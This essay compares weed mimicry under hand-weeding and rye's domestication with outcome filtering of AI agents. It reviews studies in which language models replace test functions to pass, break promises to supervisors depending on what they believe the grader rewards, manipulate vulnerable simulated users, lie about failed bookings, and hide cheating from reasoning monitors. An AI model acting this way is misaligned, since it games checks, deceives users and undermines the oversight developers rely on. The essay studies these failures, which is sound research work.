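In 2019 Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University and his colleagues published a study of the genomes of 328 plants from the Yangtze River basin. According to ZJU Newsroom's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), the plants fell into a mimetic group, a non-mimetic group and a mixed one. The mimetic group split from the non-mimetic group about 1,000 years ago and had lower genetic diversity, a sign that at some point few of its plants left descendants. The parts of its genome that had been under selection contained 87 genes that probably affect the plant's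 shape, including one that controls how upright the shoots grow.

The resemblance also had to be inherited, and the team's fieldwork suggests that it was. Springer Nature Communities' *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by a member of the team, describes growing more than 800 samples in one experimental field, with three plantings of each. Because the plants grew under the same conditions, any differences between them were probably genetic.

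Genomes can show that selection took place and roughly when, but not that weeding caused it. The date fits that explanation, because China's population was growing fast under the Song dynasty and rice was in great demand, so farmers may have weeded more thoroughly. Barnyard grass is also a major weed in the United States, but the rice-like form never became widespread in the country's main rice region. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American rice farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand.

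Weeding would not have needed to be very accurate. Barnyard grass has one generation a year, so by the odds formula, a form with a 1.4% advantage per generation would go from one plant in a million to half of all plants in 1,000 years.

When farmers change the operator, the weeds adapt to the new one. McElroy argues that herbicide resistance is also a kind of mimicry, since a resistant weed "looks different" to the herbicide even if it looks the same to us. This stretches the term, because a resistant weed needn't visibly resemble the crop, but the selection works the same way. McElroy also expects that robots that use sensors to recognize weeds could again select for weeds that look like crops.

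Adapting to one filter can make a plant worse at other things. McElroy notes that the rice-like barnyard grass is less able to live as a weed where there is seasonal drought. The Springer Nature account leaves open whether mimicry itself puts the plant at a disadvantage, and whether herbicides are now making barnyard grass less like rice.

### Rye, the weed that became a crop

Barnyard grass fits the prediction that filtering favors concealment. After about 1,000 years, its rice-like form looks more like rice but still produces no rice. Rye is the best biological case for the opposing view, that filtering favors genuine performance.

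Rye first grew as a weed among wheat and barley. Its Turkish name means "the plant that torments the wheat and barley", and Vavilov described Afghan farmers sweeping its ears out of their fields with brooms. According to McElroy, rye went through two filters. Early farmers pulled up plants that didn't look like wheat or barley, which favored rye that did. Wild grasses drop their seeds, but farmers could gather and resow only what was still on the plant, so the harvest then favored rye that kept its seeds on the ear. Rye also developed larger grains.

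The second filter explains why rye turned out differently from barnyard grass. An upright green seedling gives a rice farmer nothing to eat, but large grains that stay on the ear are much of what makes a cereal worth growing, so a weed that gets through the harvest by having them has become more like food. An outcome filter for AI agents can likewise favor traits that are useful to the user or traits that only help the agent pass. A patch can easily pass tests on five dates without repairing the function. If the tests covered every date the program will ever handle, any patch that passed would give the user the right answers, even if it worked in an unusual way.

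But the filter does not fully explain rye's improvement. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2025) traces the change using measurements of ancient grains. Rye probably reached Europe as a weed more than 6,000 years ago, but its grains there became markedly wider only in the first millennium BC, by about 29% over 500 to 1,000 years. That is roughly two to six times as fast as the same change in wheat and barley. Fuller and colleagues infer from this speed that farmers were by then choosing seed at least partly on purpose. If so, rye grew as a weed in European fields for some 3,000 years and improved quickly when people paid attention to it.

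Rye also tolerates cold and poor soil better than wheat does, an advantage that no farmer had selected for. In Afghanistan and Central Asia, Vavilov saw some rye mixed with the wheat at lower elevations, more rye higher up, and only rye above the elevations where wheat could grow. Farmers preferred wheat but adopted rye where wheat did badly.

The farmers who planted wheat and harvested rye also didn't get the crop they intended, but they accepted it because they wanted food more than they wanted wheat. A user might similarly be happy with an agent that solved a different problem from the one assigned, but only if the result happened to serve a broader aim the user had.

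McElroy calls rye an extreme case, since very few wild plants become crops after becoming weeds. Crop-like traits don't guarantee that a weed will become a crop. *Echinochloa*, the genus of barnyard grass, includes two species from which farmers domesticated millets. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* also describes a paddy weed that remains a weed even though it has the largest grains of any variety of its species.

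Annual bluegrass invades golf putting greens, and one form of it tolerates very close mowing. McElroy reports that greenkeepers often leave this form alone because it makes decent turf. If the mowing stops, it may return to its ordinary form within several generations, so the improvement may not last without the filter.

### What domestication does and does not answer

Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI development to the domestication of dogs, mainly dispute Hendrycks's argument that selection tends to produce selfish AI systems. They point out that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting or for what purpose. Blind selection often favors selfishness because an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring. A breeder who kills or sterilizes aggressive dogs reverses that advantage.

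Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are highly domesticated, because developers decide which models to train, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous.

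This is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish agents. The result of selection depends on the criterion, and fighting dogs are another example of this. Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe".

It is a weaker answer to the problem of concealed deviation. Rice farmers were intelligent, had a clear aim and removed every weed they recognized, but their weeding still appears to have favored the mimics. Boudry and Friederich could reply that barnyard grass was never domesticated, because it seeded itself. A developer has more control than that, because only the runs the developer selects enter the training data. But choosing which runs to copy doesn't let the developer choose which traits are copied with them.

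Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection, which Boudry and Friederich also discuss, fits outcome filtering well. Methodical selection is deliberate breeding for a chosen trait. In unconscious selection, people favor some animals or plants and change the breed without intending to. People who filter agents by outcome select methodically for passing tests and unconsciously for how the agents pass them.

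Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition between companies would undermine the comparison. They cite aviation, where rival airlines made flying safer because customers and regulators demanded it. But a plane crash is hard to miss and investigators examine each one thoroughly, whereas customers can punish a concealed deviation only after someone finds it. The paper's example of plant breeders who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene is closer to concealed deviation, because no one could have seen that gene by looking at the plant.

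### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Scarlet kingsnake | Rice-like barnyard grass | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what filters | Predators | Farmers weeding by hand | Tests or users |
| Can the mimic supply the real thing? | No, it has no venom | No, it produces no rice | Often, if the task is within its ability |
| How to find out | Attack the snake | Wait for the plant to mature | Read the run |
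| What offspring inherit | Genes | Genes | Potentially every step of a kept run |

The comparison is strongest for the basic mechanism. In all three cases, a look-alike can spread without any intent to deceive, and it has to match the real thing only in the features the filter checks.

The analogy fails most clearly on how hard it is to be genuine. A kingsnake would need both venom and a way to deliver it to become dangerous, and no small genetic change provides both. An agent that can list five dates can often repair the function as well. But when a task is beyond the agent's ability, it is in much the same position as the kingsnake.

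Snake mimicry also involves two species, with the harmless kingsnake depending on the reputation of a venomous one. A single AI model can instead mix honest work with deviations and so benefit from its own good record.

Developers can also check in a way that predators can't. A predator learns whether a snake is venomous by attacking it, which could be fatal. A developer who reads an honest run loses only some time. Suppose concealed deviations make up a share x of the runs that pass, a reader recognizes each one with probability r, reading a run costs R, and letting a deviation through costs H. Reading pays when

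xrH > R, or equivalently x > R/(rH).

If reading a passing run costs $10, a missed deviation costs $1,000, and the reader recognizes half of the deviations, reading is worth the cost once concealed deviations exceed 2% of passing runs. The threshold would be lower if H included the damage from training later agents on the deviation.

This gives developers a limit on deviations that the odds formula leaves out. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a reader who checks every passing run and recognizes half of the deviations exceeds the break-even coverage of one third, so deviations decline. Once they drop below 2%, reading is no longer worthwhile. If the developer then stops reading, the odds of deviation grow by half each round until reading is worthwhile again. The share of deviations would hover around 2%, much as mimics might hover around 80% of ringed snakes.

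Reading runs doesn't stop concealed deviations from spreading if readers miss too many of them. If readers recognize only a quarter, reading is worthwhile once concealed deviations exceed 4%, but their odds still grow by 12.5% per round even if the developer reads every run. Predators don't have this problem, because attacking a coral snake leaves little doubt that it is venomous.

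## Experiments that select language models on outcomes

Researchers can train several copies of one small language model on the same tasks, change what passes the filter, and compare the results within hours. They can't run the equivalent experiment on rice farming, because it would mean repeating a thousand years of farming with a different way of weeding.

### Hints that are sometimes right

In the cleanest test, Soubki and colleagues gave a small model arithmetic questions with four answer choices, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each came with a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward for the right answer and nothing for agreeing with the user.

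The copies differed only in whether their hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Another copy trained without hints. Each training run covered 1,600 questions with eight attempts at each, and the researchers ran every condition three times.

They then measured how much each copy relied on hints, using 512 new questions, each asked twice with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how much more often a copy picks a wrong answer when the hint points to it than when the hint points to another wrong answer. It ranges from 0 for a copy that ignores hints to 1 for one that always follows them.

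The copies trained on hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. The others still followed almost none.

The odds formula offers an explanation. The pass rate of copying, d, is the accuracy of the hints, and the pass rate of honest work, h, is the model's accuracy when it does the sums itself. If the model gets 35% of the sums right on its own, h is 0.35.

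| Hints that are right | Change in the odds of copying per round, if h is 35% | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 0.29 | Ignores hints |
| 25% | × 0.71 | Ignores hints |
| 50% | × 1.43 | Follows nearly every hint |
| 75% | × 2.14 | Follows nearly every hint |
| 90% | × 2.57 | Follows nearly every hint |

Most of this pattern doesn't depend on the assumed 35%. Pure guessing gets 25% right, so copying hints that are right 10% or 25% of the time gains nothing over guessing. The 50% condition is more informative because the formula works there only if the model's own accuracy is below 50%. That seems likely, since the model has only half a billion parameters and had to answer within 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left very little room to work through a problem. But the paper doesn't give the model's accuracy without hints, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.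 Measuring that accuracy and testing hints that are right 30%, 40% and 45% of the time would settle the question.

Training didn't produce every strategy that would have raised accuracy. When hints are right only 10% of the time, a guesser can raise its accuracy from 25% to 30% by ruling out the suggested answer. A guesser that always did this would score −0.33 on the measure of reliance, but the copies trained on such hints stayed near zero.

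Only right answers earned reward in this experiment, but the model still learned to copy the hint, a habit that fails whenever the hint is wrong. Selection favored copying when the hint was right more often than the model's own answers probably were, and favored independent answers otherwise, so the result supports the formula more than either general prediction. It is also debatable whether copying is a deviation here, since the prompt asked only for a letter, and a student who can't do the sum might sensibly accept a suggestion that is right half the time.

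### The same problems with and without a loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a study of reward hacking in a small coding model, used a less ambiguous shortcut. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. In one version of the environment, the model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. The prompt didn't mention this loophole.

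Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training without the loophole, it hacked in about 0%. After training with the loophole, about 79% of its answers failed the real tests and passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used ten names for the test function, so the model had learned to hack with more than one name.

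A replacement test can accept anything, so d is close to 100%, while honest solutions to hard problems often fail. The formula therefore predicts that hacks will grow rapidly from a very low start. In all the main runs, hacks overtook correct answers within about 80 to 100 training steps. In some runs, the model at first wrote correct answers along with a replacement test, then shifted to plain hacks, so it was unlearning how to solve the problems. This resembles the 1,000-run example, where honest successes rose at first and then fell.

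The wording of the prompt affected the hacking rate after training, which was only about 21% when the prompt explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a hack rate measured in one environment may not carry over to a slightly different one.

The comparison is useful because both sides used the same model, problems and training method. Selecting on outcomes produced mostly cheating when cheating could pass, and almost none when it couldn't.

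### Skill gained from outcomes alone

A second experiment gives some indication of how much real skill such a filter can produce. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters on school-level word problems and rewarded only a correct final number. Over 20 updates, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 63%. When they allowed training to change every layer of the network, the share rose from 31% to 70%.

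These scores come from the training questions, but memorization can't explain much of the gain. Each run drew 640 questions from a pool of 2,000, so most were new to the model when it answered them. Learning to stop after the answer may explain more. The scoring program read the last answer in the text, so a model that solved the question correctly but then invented and answered another would lose credit.

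Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove when a reward for right answers should also improve the reasoning behind them. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that faulty reasoning does. If a share p of the model's attempts use correct reasoning, the average reward is

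μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, strengthens an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds this average, divided by the standard deviation σ. The average push is then

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use faulty reasoning, which gives the right answer 30% of the time. The push from training is +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning, so correct reasoning becomes more common even though nobody reads the reasoning.

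This is the threshold from the odds formula, with α in place of h and β in place of d. Wen and colleagues assume that α is larger than β because pretraining has given models a strong sense of logic. That is reasonable for a word problem, where a muddled calculation rarely gives the exact answer. But in the LeetCode environment, a bad solution with a replacement test passes almost every time, so the assumption fails and the theorem can't show which of the two predictions is right.

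Wen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a model with 32 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that an untrained model catches up with a trained one if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggested that training only made existing abilities easier to bring out. Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. Another AI model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks, so the result depends on that model's reliability.

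A model can be skilled at a task without giving an honest account of how it reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared gains in accuracy with changes in how much the written reasoning influenced the answer, and found no significant correlation (0.17). On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and was hard to verify, models trained to answer directly finished within about five percentage points of those trained to reason first. On tasks where the reasoning had high influence, high verifiability, or both, models trained to reason first led by about 18 points. On the first group of tasks, the models became more accurate without relying much on what they wrote. A developer who read that reasoning to see how the model solved the task would learn little from it, even though the model wasn't cheating.

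### Judges who see only the message

Work that only looks correct is more likely to satisfy a human judge than a check against an exact numerical answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in models trained on human feedback with ordinary methods and no reward designed to invite cheating. After training, the models wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the human evaluators came up with. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. This is what one would expect if the filter removed the mistakes that people noticed and left the others.

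Later work replaced the human judges with simulated ones, which made larger experiments possible. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The simpler of two training methods then trained the model on the version most readers preferred and the reasoning that led to it. The readers saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against a source.

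A separate AI model compared new messages with the original product description, biography or article, and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. In the table below, the gain in wins is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in wins, percentage points | Messages flagged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
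| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

The share of messages flagged rose in five of the six cases, which supports the prediction that filtering leads to deception. It fell for Llama's social media posts even though they became more popular, so greater audience approval doesn't always come with more false claims. In every case, more than nine in ten messages still passed the check.

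Most of the changes are also small enough that chance could explain them. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misrepresentations in sales rose from about nine to about 15, and Llama's from 23 to 25. The small standard deviations El and Zou report come from running the AI checker three times, so they don't capture chance variation in the messages each model wrote. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 41, is harder to attribute to chance.

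By the odds formula, messages containing disinformation would have to win about 61% of their contests to raise its rate in Qwen's campaign messages from 5.7% to 7.0% in one round. That advantage is plausible for bolder messages. Selection can't fully explain the increase in Qwen's social media posts. Keeping the better of two versions can at most roughly double the odds of a rare trait, but the odds of disinformation rose by a factor of 2.4. The excess may be due to chance, or training may have changed the model's writing in ways that selection alone doesn't explain.

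El and Zou can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they compared their trained models only with untrained ones, not with copies trained on randomly chosen messages.

The abstract overstates how closely the gains and harms are linked. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods. Its figures for elections combine results from two different models. Its largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from the same model and training method as the gain reported with it. That model, which was also trained to predict readers' comments, increased the share of posts containing disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%.

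El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated readers' preferences. When shown two product descriptions, participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This supports the finding that training made the model more persuasive, but it is weak evidence of whether participants would have caught false claims, because they weren't asked to look for them.

### More hacking from honest answers

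In the experiments so far, a bad behavior could spread because some runs with that behavior passed the filter. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, reports a case where hacking increased even though the filter removed every hack.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers might expect 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass such a test is to write a special case for it. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

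They then kept only honest answers, sampling up to ten times per problem to find one. An AI judge screened the answers, and the researchers removed two or three hacks it had missed. They trained the model on the remaining 146 answers but left out the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original.

The odds formula can't produce this result. It assumes that descendants repeat what their parents did, so with no hacks among the kept runs, it predicts none in the next round. The kept runs gave honest answers, but their reasoning often wasn't focused on the task. Half mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one run, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test and then wrote the correct function. Training reinforced each whole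 run, including the reasoning about tests.

A control supports this explanation. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest answers. When they removed it, hacking rose because the model learned to produce the kind of reasoning the instruction had encouraged, even without being prompted. In terms of the Price equation, selection reduced hacking, but transmission increased it by more.

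The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4o hacked more after training on the 146 answers, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had started with high rates, hacked less after training on the same answers. All of them still hacked more than copies trained with the instruction in place. One reader suggested that honest endings matter more for a model that already hacks often, since it has little left to learn about considering a hack.

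The experiment weakens the optimistic reply, which assumes that a filter able to recognize every bad result will pass on only good behavior. It isn't evidence that filtering favors concealment, because the hacks didn't pass the filter. Azarbal and colleagues also say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They didn't train a copy on the answers alone, without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly what carried the habit.

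### Attention to the grader in an o3 training run

These experiments use small models or brief training. The best evidence from a large production run comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI, who studied reward-seeking in versions of the o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavior may not reveal reward-seeking while the grader rewards what the developers want.

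The researchers avoided this problem by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not an AI acting on them, so the model had no behavior to imitate. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

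Each copy then faced a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
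| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences.

This is evidence that the model is sensitive to the grader, but not that training favored concealment. A run that breaks the promise and delivers working code would pass an outcome filter, so it would count as a concealed deviation. But the experiment compares two beliefs the researchers planted, and the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The same model might produce very honest runs under a grader that read every step and rewarded honesty.

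The figures don't show that promise-breaking became more common during training either. Without the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time, but the early version's rate was also well above 40%. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty and so reduced promise-breaking in general. The difference between the two beliefs did clearly grow.

That difference still matters for the argument about filtering, because strategic concealment requires an agent to adjust its behavior to what it believes about the filter. The late version did this more than the early one. The promise test doesn't measure whether the late version would use this ability to hide a failure.

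To check whether the change was specific to the grader, Apollo Research and OpenAI repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They put the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in conflict two at a time, which required 36 separately trained copies of each of four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise task, but results were mixed on the two other main evaluations.

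The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found that none accounted for the change. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. They also had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, so if someone doesn't find reward-seeking in another model, as vigji didn't in Olmo 3, it may be absent or the method may need further adjustment.

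Findings from another developer offer some support. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes easier-to-hack environments from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. This suggests that attention to the grader was helping the model score well, in which case selection would favor it.

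### What spreads from a learned hack

A model that learns to cheat on tests might learn only that trick or something broader. Apollo Research and OpenAI could examine this with two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files.

The researchers applied the same method to a style choice unrelated to editing tests: whether to build a list in one line or with a loop. In the original gpt-oss-120b model, reversing the planted beliefs changed how often the model used the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average. In the version that had learned to hack, the change was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original model and 15 in the hacking version. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned, so the hacking versions had apparently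 become more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b showed more explicit reward-seeking than Kimi, which fits the larger effect in gpt-oss-120b.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). As Soubki and colleagues summarize the result, training that rewards one narrow bad behavior can lead a model to behave badly in broader ways that were never part of the task, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the calendar example, an agent rewarded for listing the five tested dates might become less trustworthy in work that involves no tests.

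One possible explanation is hitchhiking, in which training makes an unrewarded trait more common because it tends to occur in responses that are rewarded for something else. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, in which some responses had a trait that didn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common overall when it was more common among good responses, and less common when it was more common among bad ones. They compare this to an experiment Dmitry Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

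Emergent misalignment may need a different explanation, because the broader behavior need not appear in any run that training rewards. The model could instead be generalizing from the hack, for instance by learning that it is acceptable to do what its developers don't want. Evidence on inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that a hack is allowed, gives some support to this explanation. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic's researchers used the technique to reduce the spread of misalignment from reward hacking. In the paper's own experiments, it only partly prevented models from learning the hack itself, and results varied widely between runs. A developer might therefore limit the broader misalignment and still end up with an agent that uses the hack.

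## Experiments that change how much is checked

According to the odds formula, the odds of concealed deviation fall once coverage passes the break-even level. Testing this requires a study that changes how much is checked but keeps the work the same. Researchers have run such studies on language models, and economists have run larger ones on people, including road builders in Indonesia and pollution auditors in India.

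### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Each solution had several written steps and ended in a whole number.

The researchers trained one version of the model with an outcome filter in the strict sense. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number, and they repeated this for up to five rounds. They trained another version to imitate complete solutions that people had written, so its training covered every step.

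The researchers also trained checkers, separate models that choose the best of the 96 solutions. One checker learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right number. Another also learned from people who had marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Finally, pairs of raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each system.

| Training | Who picks the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
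|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome filter | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome filter | Outcome-trained checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained checker | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the outcome filter let through far more bad reasoning. In one case, a model correctly arrived at 12 face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The model was apparently trying to solve the problem, so this error is not a deviation. The study therefore measures how much faulty work an outcome filter misses, a broader category than cheating.

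The ratings were noisy. The 12.4% figure is an average over raters, and it would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough. The paper's summary also overstates the result by saying that every model trained directly on final answers had wrong steps in at least 12.4% of its right answers. The paper reports a rate of 3.7% for one model that learned from human solutions before outcome filtering and had a checker choose its answers. The effect of an outcome filter depends heavily on the model's habits before filtering.

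For the model that imitated people, the outcome-trained checker cut the odds of a wrong step by 64%, as much as a reader who rejects 64% of flawed solutions and no sound ones. It did so although its training labels didn't mark which steps were wrong. Its ratings of individual steps matched human ratings 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user can improve the user's rating, so they expect outcome feedback to do worse in other domains.

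DeepSeek's later report on its R1 model (January 2025) lists training with step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts, because individual steps were hard to define and judge, and a model trained against a learned checker ends up exploiting the checker's flaws. DeepSeek still found such checkers useful for ranking finished answers. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step rewards but derives them from outcome labels and updates the checker throughout training, partly to make it harder to exploit.

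Checking steps also helps only if the written steps influence the answer, and the previous section described models whose written reasoning had little influence.

### A model that singled out two users in a hundred

An average level of checking can hide a gap if the model behaves differently with different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some were tempted to do something harmful. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", rewarded encouragement.

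Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before training.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on break-even coverage. Suppose sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable users, while encouragement pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users.

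| Behavior | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Always encourages | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The averages are misleading, as they were for the agent that took shortcuts only on hard tasks. Among gameable users, the break-even coverage is 1 − 30/90, or 67%, although the first two rows suggest that no checking is necessary. Even with perfect recognition, the developer would have to read two thirds of all conversations to reach that coverage, or 1.3% if it can tell which users are gameable. The model identified these users from its input, so a developer might be able to identify them too.

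A small random sample is unlikely to reveal the problem. In a sample of 50 conversations, the chance that none involves a gameable user is 36%.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn this kind of targeting, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward bad advice. They found similar harmful behavior in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, when every user was gameable.

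### Vetoes and monitors

Williams and colleagues then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the conversations and veto harmful ones before they could enter the training data. The veto often reduced harmful behavior, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best.

In the most informative failure, an assistant's ticket-booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. Without vetoes, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With vetoes, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model detected the lie but often missed the subtler behavior. The odds formula predicts this result when a reader catches one kind of deviation and overlooks another.

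Examining every conversation was therefore not enough, just as the tests in Eicher's simulation could activate a harmful belief without recognizing it.

In the therapy setting, the veto model could recognize much of the bad advice, but the trained model still learned to give it, apparently from the borderline conversations that got through. This resembles the experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest answers, because in both cases the model learned behavior that the filter had not approved.

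Mixing general safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training models against a monitor of their reasoning can reduce visible cheating while teaching some models to hide their cheating.

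OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Coverage of those runs depends on how many deviations the monitors recognize.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Developers can also reward the conduct they want instead of looking for misconduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model had cited is real, and a good response retracts the claim. A comparison model trained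 on only the usual data, with the same computing power.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations that the researchers hadn't used in training. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking and health advice, among other things.

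In a stricter test, all the trait conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its score for good behavior rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, which is still low.

The improvement came from the trait reward rather than the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with that reward, but on none when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness.

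These results support the optimistic view of filtering more strongly than most of the evidence so far. Grading conduct in one conversation out of 20 changed behavior in many situations that were not graded. In terms of the odds formula, the training probably reduced the share of runs that deviate, which left fewer concealed deviations for the filter to spread.

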